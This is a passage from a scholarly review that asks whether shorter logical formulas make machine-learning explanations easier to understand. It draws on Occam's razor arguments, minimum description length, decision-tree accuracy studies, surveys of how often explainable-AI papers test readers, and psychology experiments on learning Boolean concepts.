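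This objection predates the theorem. *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2023) recounts that Judea Pearl derived similar results in 1978 and remarked that simplicity played only an incidental part in them. Any other set with the same number of hypotheses would have given the same results. In 2020 the philosopher Daniel Herrmann based an "anti-Occam" algorithm on this point. It considers only the most complex hypotheses and, he argued, learns just as well.

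Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that Herrmann's algorithm isn't well defined, because a hypothesis may have infinitely many representations, with no most complex one. Shalizi doubts this, and thinks the algorithm is well defined once we choose a way to write hypotheses down, which the original theorem also requires. Keinath-Esmail and Louis also reply that a learner that doesn't know the true rule needs some way to ensure that its class of hypotheses contains that rule, which seems to me a better argument.

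A learner that starts with the shortest formulas and keeps raising the length limit will eventually reach the true rule, while an arbitrary list of hypotheses may never include it. Keinath-Esmail and Louis call this advantage of ordering hypotheses by length pragmatic. They agree with Herrmann that the theorem gives no reason to think simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, and they note that ordering by any other discrete quantity with a lowest value could provide the same advantage.

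Sterkenburg offers probably the most careful recent defence of the razor in machine learning, but he defends a preference for simple classes of hypotheses rather than simple individual hypotheses. He measures a class's simplicity by its VC dimension, the largest number of cases that its hypotheses can label in every possible way. When the VC dimension is lower, a learner needs fewer examples to guarantee a hypothesis close to the best in the class, which is a reason to choose a simpler class. However, the best hypothesis in a very simple class may be poor. VC dimension can also differ sharply from description length. For example, the curves sin(αx) have a single adjustable number, α, but their VC dimension is infinite.

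His follow-up, *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor: Regularization* (2025), deals with learners that trade accuracy on the examples for simplicity. Such a learner has a series of classes, gives each a weight, and minimises the error on the examples plus a penalty proportional to

√((VC dimension − log weight − log δ) / m)

Sterkenburg argues that anyone who wants the guarantee must accept this kind of trade-off, and that doing so does not require assuming that the truth is simple. This is a reason to penalise rich classes, but not long formulas as such. He notes that a class of only a few highly complex hypotheses still counts as simple. The weights also need only sum to at most 1, so a learner could put a 90-symbol formula in a class of its own and give it the largest weight.

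### Minimum description length

A related argument treats learning as compression. The principle of minimum description length, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, is to prefer the hypothesis that allows the shortest description of the data. In its simplest form it uses a two-part code. Imagine that a clerk must send a colleague the lender's decisions on a group of applicants whose answers to p, q and r the colleague already has. The first part of the message is a formula, and the second lists the applicants for whom the formula gives the wrong decision. The best formula is the one that minimises

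length of the formula + length of the list of exceptions

Both lengths are in bits. With three variables and three connectives there are six symbols, so each symbol of the formula takes log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. For the exceptions, the clerk sends how many there are and then which of the possible selections of that size is the right one. If all eight combinations of answers are equally common, the messages have these lengths:

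| Message | 8 applicants | 40 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Every decision, one by one | 8.0 bits | 40.0 bits |
| "p" and its exceptions | 10.6 bits | 37.6 bits |
| (p and (q or r)) or (q and r), no exceptions | 26.4 bits | 28.6 bits |

With eight applicants, no formula here is worth sending. With forty, the nine-symbol formula beats the one-symbol formula "p", because "p" has ten exceptions and listing them takes a lot of space. So the principle favours the shortest formula only when the candidates fit the data equally well, as they do when an explanation has to reproduce a model exactly.

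The result depends on the code. Adding the counting operator AtLeast2 brings the number of symbols to seven, at 2.8 bits each, and shortens the lender's policy from 23.3 bits to 11.2. Every formula that doesn't use the operator becomes about 9% longer. This is an improvement on counting symbols, where a new operator doesn't lengthen any other formula. Giving every behaviour its own operator also no longer helps. Ten variables allow 2^1,024 different behaviours, so if each has its own name, a typical name needs 1,024 bits, which is as long as a list of all the outputs. But whoever designs the code can still give a short name to any particular behaviour.

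Sterkenburg makes the same point about formal languages generally, arguing that any hypothesis that is simple in one language is complex in some other. He says more refined versions of minimum description length avoid the problem by measuring the complexity of whole classes, but this doesn't help someone choose between two formulas. Some theorists hope that Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object, can provide an objective measure. Changing the programming language alters that length by at most a constant, but for a formula of ten or twenty symbols the constant can outweigh everything else. The choice of code matters just as much when researchers apply description length to the insides of neural networks.

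### Whether simpler models predict better

In 1999 the computer scientist Pedro Domingos distinguished two principles that people had been calling Occam's razor. The first is to prefer the simpler of two models that will be equally accurate on new cases, because simplicity is a goal in itself. The second is to prefer the simpler of two models that make equally many errors on the training data, because the simpler one will probably be more accurate on new cases. Domingos accepted the first, which he understood as a preference for comprehensible models, and rejected the second as a general principle.

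The second argument can be tested without readers. Murphy and Pazzani (1994), in *Exploring the Decision Forest*, used a massively parallel computer to build every decision tree that fitted a set of training data perfectly. Their main target rule was "X and Y and Z, or A and B", which needs a tree with at least eight tests. Its five true-or-false features give 32 possible cases. In each of 100 trials, they built the trees from 20 random cases and tested them on the other 12.

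Average error rose with tree size from seven tests to sixteen, which is consistent with Occam's razor. It did not rise steadily among smaller trees. Trees with five tests were more accurate than trees with four, and trees with seven were more accurate than trees with six. The pattern persisted when Murphy and Pazzani discarded unrepresentative training sets. It was clearest when they trained on 31 of the 32 cases, because a tree with fewer than eight tests cannot express the rule, so any such tree that classified those 31 correctly had to misclassify the remaining one.

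Their other results support Occam's razor more. When the target was a single feature or a conjunction of two, the smallest trees were the most accurate. Even for the harder rule, choosing the smallest tree that fit the data worked better on average than choosing one larger by any fixed number of tests. Murphy reported in 1995 that a preference for simple or complex classifiers did well when it matched the complexity of the classifier that best described the target.

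Webb (1996), in *Further Experimental Evidence against the Utility of Occam's Razor*, enlarged trees built by C4.5, a standard program that stops splitting the data once its tree accounts for them well enough. This can leave large regions that contain no training cases but still get a label. In his illustration, C4.5 labels everything with A ≤ 5 as positive, based on three positive cases. All five cases with B > 5 are negative, and none of them has A ≤ 5. A new case with A ≤ 5 and B > 5 would resemble three positive cases in one respect and five negative cases in another, so Webb's program adds a branch that labels this region negative.

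The larger tree gives the same answer as the original on every training case, so the second razor favours the original. Yet the larger trees were more accurate on average across a range of common learning tasks. This is good evidence that size alone is a poor guide to accuracy, but weaker evidence against looking for the smallest tree, since C4.5 does not try to find it and Webb's program added only branches that had some support in the data.

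Esmeir and Markovitch (2007), in *Occam's Razor Just Got Sharper*, came to the opposite conclusion. They sampled the trees consistent with the training data in many real-world domains and found that smaller trees tended to be more accurate, with a statistically significant correlation in most domains. This is compatible with Murphy and Pazzani's results, where the smaller of two randomly chosen trees was more often the better one. Small trees therefore seem to have an advantage in many practical problems, though not a dependable one. The advantage cannot be universal, because Cullen Schaffer proved in 1994 that no preference among hypotheses beats any other when averaged over all possible learning problems.

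### From predicting well to being understood

Even if the second razor were always right, it would give no reason to choose among formulas that mean the same thing. Webb gives the example of a rule for people aged 20 to 40 and a longer rule for people aged 20 to 30 or 30 to 40. Both rules cover the same people, so they are equally accurate. The global problem of Jaakkola and colleagues is to find the smallest formula equivalent to a given one, so all the candidates are equally accurate and accuracy gives no reason to prefer any of them.

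Kuusisto and Janhunen argue for short formulas on grounds of both accuracy and interpretability. They search formulas of increasing length and stop where the formulas begin to overfit, fitting accidents of the training data and losing accuracy on new data. On a German dataset of 1,000 credit decisions, this produced a formula of size 6, which grants credit to applicants who are employed at managerial level or who do not have both a negative balance and a requested loan of above-median duration. It was wrong 27% of the time, against 24% for a neural network. The accuracy argument applies to this use of length. But they also state that short length guarantees that the formulas are immediately interpretable, and they offer no evidence from readers for that claim.

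Another of their formulas, for recognising benign tumours, shows why the two claims are separate. The formula "not (((p and q) or r) and s)" has size 8, and the equivalent "not s or (not r and not (p and q))" has size 10. To understand the first, the reader has to work out a nested condition and then negate it, while the second states directly what makes a tumour count as benign. Some readers may well find the longer formula easier, and no theorem about learning could prove them wrong.

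The learning bound can support claims about an explanation's faithfulness to a model. If the examples are the model's own outputs, an "error" is a disagreement between the formula and the model. Suppose a lender's program uses ten yes-or-no facts, and a formula of at most nine symbols matches it on 524 random applicants. With the same 95% confidence as before, the formula disagrees with the program on no more than 5% of applicants from the same population. This is useful to know about an explanation, but a formula from the set of 1,000 unreadable ones would have the same guarantee after matching the program on 199 applicants.

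Fürnkranz and colleagues also accept that a rule learner needs a bias towards simplicity to avoid overfitting, but deny that simpler rules are therefore more interpretable. They quote Michael Pazzani, the co-author of the tree experiments, who wrote in 2000 that no study had shown that people find smaller models more comprehensible. Domingos's first razor doesn't show this either, because treating a preference for simplicity as a preference for comprehensibility assumes that simpler models are more comprehensible.

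### Working memory

One argument for small explanations is that people can keep only a few things in mind at once, so they cannot follow an explanation that requires more. The usual citation is George Miller's 1956 paper on the "magical number seven." Miller observed that people can repeat back about seven items after hearing them once. In a 2001 review, Nelson Cowan put the limit nearer four when people cannot rehearse the items or group them together.

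The unit in both cases is the chunk, and Miller's main point was that chunks can hold very different amounts of information. People could repeat about nine binary digits, but also about five English words, which carry far more information. Miller described a colleague, Sidney Smith, who learned to recode groups of binary digits, so that 101 became "five". With practice, Smith could repeat about 40 binary digits without error, because the recoding left him fewer things to remember. Similarly, a reader can remember the lamp formula's 1,024 literals only by recognising them as one chunk, "an odd number of switches are up".

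A limit on chunks supports a preference for short formulas only if longer formulas make readers hold more in mind at once, and often they don't. A reader can check a conjunction of 20 literals, which has a size of at least 39, by going through the literals in order and remembering only whether all of them have held so far. Another formula might join 16 literals in pairs, then join the pairs, and so on up to a single connective. This formula is shorter, with a size as low as 31, but a reader who works out every part must at some point keep five values in mind, which is more than Cowan's limit. Like the conjunction, a list of 50 short rules takes little memory to read, since a reader who has reached the thirtieth rule only needs to know that the first 29 did not apply.

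Miller's subjects had to remember items they could no longer see. Someone reading an explanation can usually look back at it or write down intermediate results. The memory limit should therefore matter most when people hear an explanation once or have to apply it later without the text. Its effect should also depend on their experience, because an experienced loan officer may see "two of the three usual criteria" where a new applicant sees six separate literals.

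## Surveys of how often the assumption is tested

The memory argument is also a common justification for using size to measure how understandable an explanation is. Dembinsky and colleagues use it to argue for concise explanations in their review of evaluation methods. They cite Miller's 1956 paper, a 2019 review of social-science work on explanation by the computer scientist Tim Miller, and a 2023 survey of evaluation methods. They also state that only studies with people can establish whether an explanation is interpretable, which makes size a proxy. Several surveys have counted how often researchers run such studies.

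### Size as a stand-in for understanding

Dembinsky and colleagues sorted the measures they found in 362 publications into 41 groups. Size is the third largest group, with 51 publications. Only comparisons with a known correct explanation (119) and tests that alter the features an explanation marks as important (75) have more. What counts as size depends on the kind of explanation:

| Kind of explanation | What the reader gets | Measure of size |
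|---|---|---|
| Surrogate model | a tree, rule set or graph that imitates the model | depth, nodes or leaves; rules or conditions per rule; nodes and edges |
| Feature attribution | a score for each feature's influence on the output | features that score above some threshold, or how concentrated the scores are |
| Examples | typical or contrasting cases | number of cases |
| Concepts | scores for higher-level properties, such as a visual pattern | concepts that score above some threshold, or all the concepts tested |
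| Text | a justification in words | words or sentences |

The last two rows are suggestions, since Dembinsky and colleagues found no publication that measured size for those kinds. File size in bytes is a further measure that applies to every kind, on the assumption that sparse explanations compress well. Few measures of any sort come with a threshold for a good explanation, so readers can tell from a count of leaves that one tree is smaller than another, but not whether either is small enough to understand.

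The 51 publications all proposed a way to measure size. Dembinsky and colleagues left out papers that only applied an existing measure, so the number of papers that use size is probably much larger. They also left out papers that evaluated explanations only with people, so their review cannot show how often anyone has tested these measures with readers.

A measure also becomes less informative once a method has optimised it. Dembinsky and colleagues raise this problem for surrogate models and examples, citing Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people aim at it. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a clear case, a 2013 rule learner whose designers tried to make its rules as comprehensible as possible by using few rules and few conditions. A low count of rules and conditions would then show that the program minimises well, but not whether a reader can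 follow the rules.

In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) list "compactness" among twelve properties of a good explanation. They summarize it as "Less is more" and justify it by people's limited cognitive capacity. They also cite Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim (2017), who wrote that proxies such as size are most suitable after user studies have confirmed that people can interpret the class of models being measured. By that standard, a paper on decision trees may report size alone if someone has already shown that people understand decision trees. Choosing the smallest tree also requires evidence that people understand small trees better than large ones.

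### How often researchers test readers

Nauta and colleagues searched twelve major conferences on AI, data mining and related fields for papers from 2014 to 2020 with words like "explain" or "interpretable" in their titles. Of the 606 papers they found, 312 were full papers that introduced a method for explaining a model, and they recorded how each of these evaluated its explanations. A third gave only anecdotal evidence, such as a few examples that looked reasonable, while 58% included a quantitative evaluation and 22% included a user study. Only 23% of the papers with user studies, or about 5% of the 312, tested experts in the relevant field. The share with only anecdotal evidence fell over the period, but the share with a user study stayed at around 20%.

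Most of these user studies probably reveal little about size. The review's reference lists include 39 papers that measured the size of explanations and 24 that asked people to predict a model's output from an explanation, counting papers that apply or compare existing methods. Only six papers are on both lists, and those six may not have compared short explanations with long ones, which a test of the assumption would require.

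Some researchers deliberately avoid testing explanations on readers. Nauta and colleagues report the usual practical reasons, such as cost, poor pay on crowdsourcing platforms and results that are hard to replicate, along with an argument that user studies favour simple explanations close to what people expect over ones that reflect the model more accurately. This is a good reason not to judge faithfulness by asking readers, but it doesn't justify leaving them out when the claim is that a short explanation is easy to understand, because that claim is about readers. The argument also depends on people preferring simple explanations, which itself needs testing.

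Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report a much lower figure in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They searched Scopus, a database of published papers and preprints, for titles or abstracts that contained "XAI" or had a word such as "explainable", "interpretable" or "transparent" next to "AI" or "machine learning". This search found 18,254 papers. In 253 of them, "human" or "user" came just before a word such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". Three people judged whether each of these papers' authors had tested the explanations on people. They set 16 papers aside as off topic and counted 128 with such a test and 109 without one. The 128 are 54% of the on-topic papers and 0.7% of the original 18,254.

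The 54% is a share of papers that Suh and colleagues read. The 0.7% is right only if none of the other 18,001 papers tested anyone, which is unlikely given the search terms. "Study" is not one of them, so the search misses abstracts that mention only a "user study" or only "participants". At a rate of 0.7%, Nauta and colleagues would have found about two papers with user studies among their 312, but they found nearly 70. The samples also differ, because the 18,254 include papers that mention explainable AI without introducing a method. Suh and colleagues point out that even if their search were off by a factor of ten, only 7% of papers would have tested people. For papers that introduce a method, though, about one in five seems a better estimate than 0.7%.

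Many of the tests Suh and colleagues found were weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part. Many asked little more than whether people found the system explainable, or compared its explanations with obviously worse ones with grammatical or logical errors. Some relied on two or three experts. Such a study gets the same score as a careful experiment on comprehension.

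In the papers that scored 0, Suh and colleagues often found a claim, sometimes only implied, that an explanation was "intuitively obvious" because it was concise or written in natural language. They accept conciseness as a reasonable place to start, but object that even a short text in one's native language can be confusing.

### Claims about temporal logic

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, carried out a smaller audit that bears more directly on logical formulas. They looked at papers that claim people can interpret specifications in temporal logic. Their query, which they ran on the Web of Science database for the years 2012 to 2022, was:

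(interpretable OR explainable OR transparency) "temporal logic"

The search returned 38 papers, of which 25 made the claim. Siu and colleagues gave each of the 25 two scores, following a procedure that Tim Miller and two colleagues had used in 2017. The first score runs from 0 to 2. A paper gets 1 if it cites social-science research to show that its way of making specifications interpretable suits human readers, and 2 if it also builds that research into its algorithm. The second score is 1 if people other than the authors interpreted specifications that the method had produced, and 0 otherwise. On the first score, 22 papers got 0 and three got 1. All 25 got 0 on the second.

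The query requires the phrase "temporal logic", so the audit omits papers about rule sets or decision trees that lack it. The sample is also small. If the 25 papers were a random sample from a larger literature, finding no tests among them would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 11%. A paper also gets 0 on the second score even if other researchers have already tested readers on similar formulas. Siu and colleagues found a few such experiments, all on people with some training in formal methods, and ran another with 62 participants.

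Siu and colleagues also tried to work out what researchers in this field mean by "interpretable". The term seems to mean that most or all of the numbers in a specification have a stated meaning and, sometimes, that the specification is not too large, though researchers don't say how large is too large. Only one of the papers, by Aasi and others, explicitly tried to make machine-learned specifications more interpretable, by aiming for concise decision trees. Siu and colleagues call this a reasonable heuristic but note that the paper gives no evidence that it works.

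Two other small surveys, which Suh and colleagues summarise, show how much the rate depends on the sample. In the 2017 survey that supplied the scoring procedure, Miller and colleagues examined 23 papers from a workshop on explainable AI and found no empirical tests. In 2021, Wells and Bednarz examined 25 papers on explaining agents that learn by trial and error and found user testing in eight, about a third. The 2023 and 2025 audits are not fully independent of each other, since Ho Chit Siu co-wrote both and both use criteria from the 2017 survey.

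### What researchers had tested by 2019

These rates don't show that the assumption is false, because they would be the same whether short explanations helped readers or confused them. Fürnkranz and colleagues, who are sceptical of the assumption, grant that a shorter model takes less effort to interpret than a more complex one of the same kind.

If a few good experiments had shown that people understand smaller formulas better, hundreds of papers could reasonably rely on them instead of running their own. Suh and colleagues leave open whether a paper that cites other people's experiments deserves some credit. Whether good experiments on size exist therefore matters more than whether each paper ran one, and we can't learn that from a survey that only records whether a paper tested people.

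In 2000, Pazzani complained that there was "no study that shows that people find smaller models more comprehensible". This was more serious than a low rate of testing, because a single good experiment would have answered the complaint. The closest to such an experiment in Fürnkranz and colleagues' review of the evidence is a 1993 study by Igor Kononenko, which suggested the opposite, as medical experts rejected the rules from a decision tree because they found them too short.

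By 2019 there were a few direct tests, and Fürnkranz and colleagues described the results as "limited and conflicting". Huysmans and others reported in 2011 that people answered questions about larger models less accurately, more slowly and with less confidence, although the relationship was weaker in parts of the study. In 2016, Piltaver and others found a clear relationship between the size of decision trees and their difficulty. But when Allahyari and Lavesson asked 100 students in 2011 which of two models was easier to understand, the students favoured larger models on one dataset and smaller ones on another.

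Fürnkranz and colleagues attribute part of the conflict to the studies measuring different things. Most results favouring small models concern whether people can work with a model, while those favouring larger ones also depend on what people already know about the subject. As of 2019 they knew of no earlier study that had explicitly related a model's complexity to its plausibility, so they ran one.

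## Psychology experiments on learning logical concepts

*Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (Feldman, 2000) reported experiments in which people learned a category more easily if a shorter formula could define it. This is probably the best evidence that formula length corresponds to something in the mind. The experiments used a task that psychologists call concept learning. Participants saw which objects belonged to a category and which did not, and then had to sort the same objects from memory, without ever seeing a formula.

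### Six types of category

Feldman built on a 1961 study by Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins, who used objects with three two-valued features. Suppose that each object is black or white, a triangle or a circle, and large or small. This gives eight objects and 70 ways of choosing four of them as the members of a category. Many of these categories have the same structure. "The black objects" and "the large objects", for example, differ only in which feature matters. If we ignore such differences, six types remain:

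- Type I: the black objects.
- Type II: the black triangles and the white circles, whatever their size.
- Type III: the large black objects and the small triangles.
- Type IV: the objects with at least two of the properties black, triangular and large.
- Type V: the black objects, except that the small white circle replaces the small black one.
- Type VI: the objects with an odd number of the properties black, triangular and large.

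Type IV has the same structure as the lender's two-of-three policy, and type VI is the lamp with three switches instead of eight.

*The acquisition of Boolean concepts*, a 2013 review by Goodwin and Johnson-Laird, describes the 1961 experiments. In the first, participants gradually learned a category by seeing one object at a time and guessing whether it belonged. In two others, they saw all the members and non-members together, and had to remember the category and formulate a rule for it. The objects were geometric shapes in some experiments and everyday things in others. In nearly every case, type I was easiest, followed by type II, then types III, IV and V, which were about equally hard, and finally type VI. Other researchers have since replicated this order many times.

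All six types have four members and four non-members. If people memorised the members, they would have the same amount to remember for every type, so the large differences in difficulty suggest that people were using some structure in the categories.

### Boolean complexity

Feldman proposed that a category's difficulty depends on how far its definition can be shortened. He defined a concept's Boolean complexity as the number of literals in the shortest equivalent formula that uses "and", "or" and "not". To estimate it, he started with a DNF formula that lists every member in full, which takes 12 literals for each of the six types. He then factored out repeated parts. For example, "(black and large) or (black and small)" becomes "black and (large or small)", which is just "black". He used such shortcuts instead of searching exhaustively for the shortest formula. The lengths he obtained for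 types I to VI were 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10, which match the order of difficulty from 1961.

Six types are not many to test a theory on, so Feldman extended the classification to every category with three or four features and two to four members, which gave 41 types. His objects were drawings of "amoebas" whose nuclei varied in shape, size, shading and number. Participants saw all the members of a species in the upper half of a screen and all the non-members in the lower half, for 10 to 20 seconds depending on the size of the category. They then saw every amoeba again in random order and pressed a button to say whether it belonged to the species. The study had 215 participants.

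In 35 of the types, the members and non-members differ in number. Feldman tested these types twice, once with the smaller group as the examples of the species and once with the larger group, which brought the total number of concepts to 76. Accuracy fell as Boolean complexity rose. At any given complexity, people also did better when the examples were the smaller group.

Together, these two factors explained 50% of the variance in accuracy across concepts. According to Goodwin and Johnson-Laird, the second factor contributed almost 20 percentage points, which leaves about 30 for length. When Feldman analysed the six families of concepts separately, length explained between 37% and 98% of the variance. Three of the families contain only three or four types, and a straight line can fit so few points by chance, so the high figures are weaker evidence than they seem.

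The second factor matters because length cannot explain one of the oldest findings in this field, that people learn "black and triangular" more easily than "black or triangular", since both formulas have two literals. More generally, a formula and its negation have the same Boolean complexity, because "not (p and q)" can be rewritten as "not p or not q". Feldman attributes the advantage of "and" to its smaller group of examples. If a stricter lender required all three facts, only one of the eight combinations would earn a loan. If the same effect holds for explanations, people might then learn the grounds for approval more easily than the grounds for refusal, although both take three literals.

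Feldman described difficulty as directly proportional to Boolean complexity but acknowledged that a lot of variation remained unexplained, particularly for concepts with four features. In *The logic of human learning*, a commentary published alongside the experiments, Chater (2000) called the result important within its restricted domain and asked how far it would generalise.

### The lengths were not minimal

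Some of Feldman's formulas turned out not to be the shortest. Vigo (2006), in *A Note on the Complexity of Boolean Concepts*, used a procedure based partly on the Quine–McCluskey method, a standard technique for simplifying formulas, and found shorter ones for some of the six types. For type III, Feldman's formula has six literals:

(black and (triangular or large)) or (white and triangular and small)

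An equivalent formula needs only four:

(black and large) or (triangular and small)

Type IV takes five literals, as in the lender's factored formula, so the corrected lengths for types I to VI are 1, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 10. These lengths wrongly imply that type III is as easy as type II, and that types III, IV and V differ in difficulty, when people find those three about equally hard.

Vigo (2009), in *Categorical invariance and structural complexity in human concept learning*, reports that Feldman's lengths were too long for 9 of the 41 types. Correcting them removes the theory's exact match with the 1961 order but hardly changes the broader correlation. With the smaller group as the examples, Feldman's original lengths explain 45% of the variance across the 41 types, and the corrected ones explain 42%.

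Goodwin and Johnson-Laird also object that there is no good reason to measure length using only "and", "or" and "not". If we also allow exclusive-or, type V becomes "white exclusive-or (triangular or large)" and type VI becomes "black exclusive-or triangular exclusive-or large", with three literals each. The shortest lengths for the six types are then 1, 2, 4, 5, 3 and 3, which makes type VI, the hardest, shorter than types III and IV. So the original success of Boolean complexity also depended on the choice of language.

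### Measures that do not count symbols

Vigo proposed that a concept is easy to learn if changing a feature leaves most of its members inside it. Take type IV, at least two of black, triangular and large, and swap the colour of all four members. Two of the resulting objects are still members and two are not, so the concept is half invariant to colour. The same is true of shape and size. Vigo combines the three values like the sides of a box whose diagonal we want to know:

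√(0.5² + 0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.87

He then adds one to this figure and divides the number of members by the result, which gives a "structural complexity" of 4/1.87, or 2.14. For type VI, every swap changes the number of properties from odd to even, so no member remains a member. Its invariance is 0 and its structural complexity is 4, the highest of the six. The measure reproduces the 1961 order without any adjustable numbers.

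The order of difficulty is not the same for every learner. Vigo describes a 2004 experiment in which four rhesus monkeys, rewarded with fruit pellets, learned the six types and found type II about as hard as type VI. He can reproduce the monkeys' order if he assumes they disregard one of the three features, but this assumption adds an adjustable number to the measure.

Goodwin and Johnson-Laird have a different explanation, based on Johnson-Laird's theory that people reason by imagining possibilities, which he calls mental models. A learner starts with one model for each member of the category and merges models when a feature makes no difference. The lender's policy begins with four models, one for each combination of facts that earns a loan. Two of them have p and q true and differ only in r, so they merge into "p and q". The other two, "p, not q, r" and "not p, q, r", cannot merge, which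 leaves three models. The more models a concept needs, the harder it should be to learn. The theory also needs no separate assumption to explain why "and" is easier than "or", since "black and triangular" needs one model and "black or triangular" needs two.

The measures assign these values to the six types:

| Type | Feldman's length (literals) | Corrected shortest length (literals) | Vigo's structural complexity | Mental models |
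|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 1 | 1.66 | 1 |
| II | 4 | 4 | 2.00 | 2 |
| III | 6 | 4 | 2.14 | 2 |
| IV | 6 | 5 | 2.14 | 3 |
| V | 6 | 6 | 2.34 | 3 |
| VI | 10 | 10 | 4.00 | 4 |

Counting mental models shares one of the faults of the corrected lengths, because it gives types II and III the same value. It does better on the larger set of concepts. The next table shows how much of the variance in Feldman's data each measure explains. The table includes algebraic complexity, a measure Feldman introduced in 2006 that breaks a concept into simpler regularities and weights each by the number of features it involves.

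| Predictor | 41 types, smaller group as examples | All 76 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of members alone | 27% | 24% |
| Feldman's lengths | 45% | 50%, with the smaller-group advantage as a second predictor |
| Corrected shortest lengths | 42% | not reported |
| Structural complexity | 64% | 42% |
| Algebraic complexity | not reported | about 50% |
| Number of mental models | not reported | 57% |

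The figures are not fully comparable, because Feldman's 50% comes from two predictors, while Vigo's measure and the count of mental models already take some account of the number of members. Vigo's measure does much better than length on the 41 types, but on all 76 concepts it explains less than Feldman's two predictors together. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird claim only a slight advantage for their own theory. They also report that mental models and algebraic complexity each explain some variation that the other does not, so neither is likely to be a complete explanation.

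A later comparison could not distinguish between the theories. In *Reverse-Engineering of Boolean Concepts* (2022), Kettner, Heinrich and colleagues tried to predict which concepts each person would get right, using data from an experiment in which 28 students worked out how three switches controlled a light. For each theory, they gave each student a difficulty threshold and predicted that the student would fail on concepts above it. Shortest length predicted 84.5% of the outcomes, algebraic complexity 85%, and the best version of mental models 87.6%. Assuming that every student would always succeed predicted 82.5%, and even the best theory was not significantly better. There were only nine concepts and the students made few errors, so the data could hardly have shown a difference.

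### How people describe concepts

In Goodwin and Johnson-Laird's 2011 light-switch experiment, students could try combinations of switches until they felt able to describe when the light came on, and then wrote the description in their own words. If people learned concepts by finding the shortest formula, one might expect that formula to appear in their descriptions. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird report that only 2% of the descriptions were minimal formulas, and that the correct minimal lengths did not predict how hard the problems were.

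Many descriptions did not use Boolean language. Students wrote that two switches were "in the same position", or referred to the sum of the switches turned to the right. In a second experiment, one concept that is difficult according to every theory turned out to be easy. The light came on when the switches were all on or all off. Expressing this with "and", "or" and "not" takes six literals, but "all the same" is a single familiar idea.

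These results leave open the possibility that people do prefer short descriptions, but in a richer language. Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman tried to identify that language in *The Logical Primitives of Thought* (2016). They taught 108 concepts by example to 1,596 people online. Each participant saw a set of up to five shapes, guessed which were "wudsy", a made-up alien word, and then saw the right answers. This was repeated for 25 sets, with earlier answers left on the screen.

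Piantadosi and colleagues compared several candidate languages, each with its own basic operations. One had only "not both", from which all the other Boolean connectives can be built. In that language, "p or q" takes four variable occurrences instead of two. Others had "and", "or" and "not", and some added quantifiers such as "there is" and "all". For each language, they simulated a learner that initially favours expressions built in few steps and revises its guesses as it sees more examples. The simulated learners make different mistakes because a concept that is short in one language can be long in another. The researchers fitted each simulation to people's answers on one sequence of examples and tested it on another.

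The language that best predicted people's answers had more Boolean operations than it strictly needed, and quantifiers over objects but not over properties of objects. Some concepts that have no equivalent in ordinary Boolean logic, such as "one of the smallest", were in the easiest third to learn.

This supports counting length in a language richer than "and", "or" and "not", but it is not an independent test of whether length matters, because Piantadosi and colleagues inferred the language by assuming that learners favour short expressions. They also fitted how readily the learner uses each operation, so the language can include operations that learners use less readily. That may be why a rich language did well here, while adding exclusive-or and counting it the same as "and" spoils Feldman's predictions. This suggests that a plain count of symbols is too crude a guide for designing explanations,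 because some symbols are harder for a learner than others.

### Learning a concept and reading a formula

A concept has the same Boolean complexity however it is written. The lender's policy has a complexity of 5 whether it is written as the factored formula with five literals, the DNF with six, or a list of all four successful combinations with twelve. Explanation methods that look for the smallest equivalent formula choose among such versions. Feldman's theory assigns them all the same difficulty, so his experiments provide no evidence about which version a reader would find easiest.

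A participant in a concept-learning experiment also has to notice which features matter, find a pattern and remember it, whereas someone who reads an explanation is told the pattern. Type VI was the hardest of the six types to learn from examples, but a person who reads "an odd number of these three properties" does not have to discover the rule. She still has to apply it correctly, and concept-learning experiments do not measure that separately from finding it.

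The experiments are more relevant when explanations differ in meaning. Suppose a method can give either an exact account of a model or a simpler approximation. The approximation is a different concept, and if its shortest formula is much shorter, Feldman's results suggest that people will find it easier to learn from cases and probably easier to remember. Someone who works with a system every day and learns how it behaves by watching it is in much the same position as Feldman's participants. However, the evidence covers only artificial objects with three or four features, while a credit model can have dozens.

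People can also misunderstand a description they are given. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird gave people the description "It's red and it's square, or else it's red" and asked what it could refer to. Most people listed a red square and a red object. But "or else" means that exactly one of the two parts is true, and a red square makes both true, so the description fits only red objects that are not square. Replacing "square" with "green" kept the length and logical form the same, but people made fewer errors because they know that a uniformly coloured object cannot be both red and green.

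## Experiments in which people use rule sets and decision trees

The most direct test of comprehensibility is to give people a written rule set or decision tree and have them apply it. In most of the experiments below, the explanation stayed in view while people answered, so they had little to memorise.

### Lines, chunks and repetitions

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, varied the parts of a rule set one or two at a time. They invented aliens as the subject matter so that nobody could answer from general knowledge. In the recipe domain, the rules linked an alien's circumstances to the kinds of food it would like. In the clinical domain, they linked symptoms to kinds of drugs. Each question gave three observations about a new alien and set one of three tasks:

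- Simulation: choose a food or drug that suits the alien.
- Verification: check whether a given recommendation suits it.
- Counterfactual: decide whether the answer would change if one observation were different.

Each domain had three experiments. The first varied the number of lines (2, 5 or 10) and the number of terms in each line's output (2 or 5). The second varied the number of cognitive chunks (1, 3 or 5), which here were groups of conditions that recurred in the rule set. Some chunks had a name, defined on its own line, and others were written out wherever they applied. The third varied how often each condition appeared (2 to 5 times).

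Lage and colleagues recruited 150 people online for each experiment, 900 in all, and told them to put accuracy first and speed second. They analysed the 367 who got a full set of practice questions right and never spent more than five minutes on one question. For correct answers, they estimated these effects on response time:

| Change | Clinical | Recipe |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 s | +1.0 s |
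| One more term in each output | +2.4 s | +1.6 s |
| One more chunk | +6.0 s | +5.9 s |
| Chunks written out instead of named | −13.0 s | −7.9 s |
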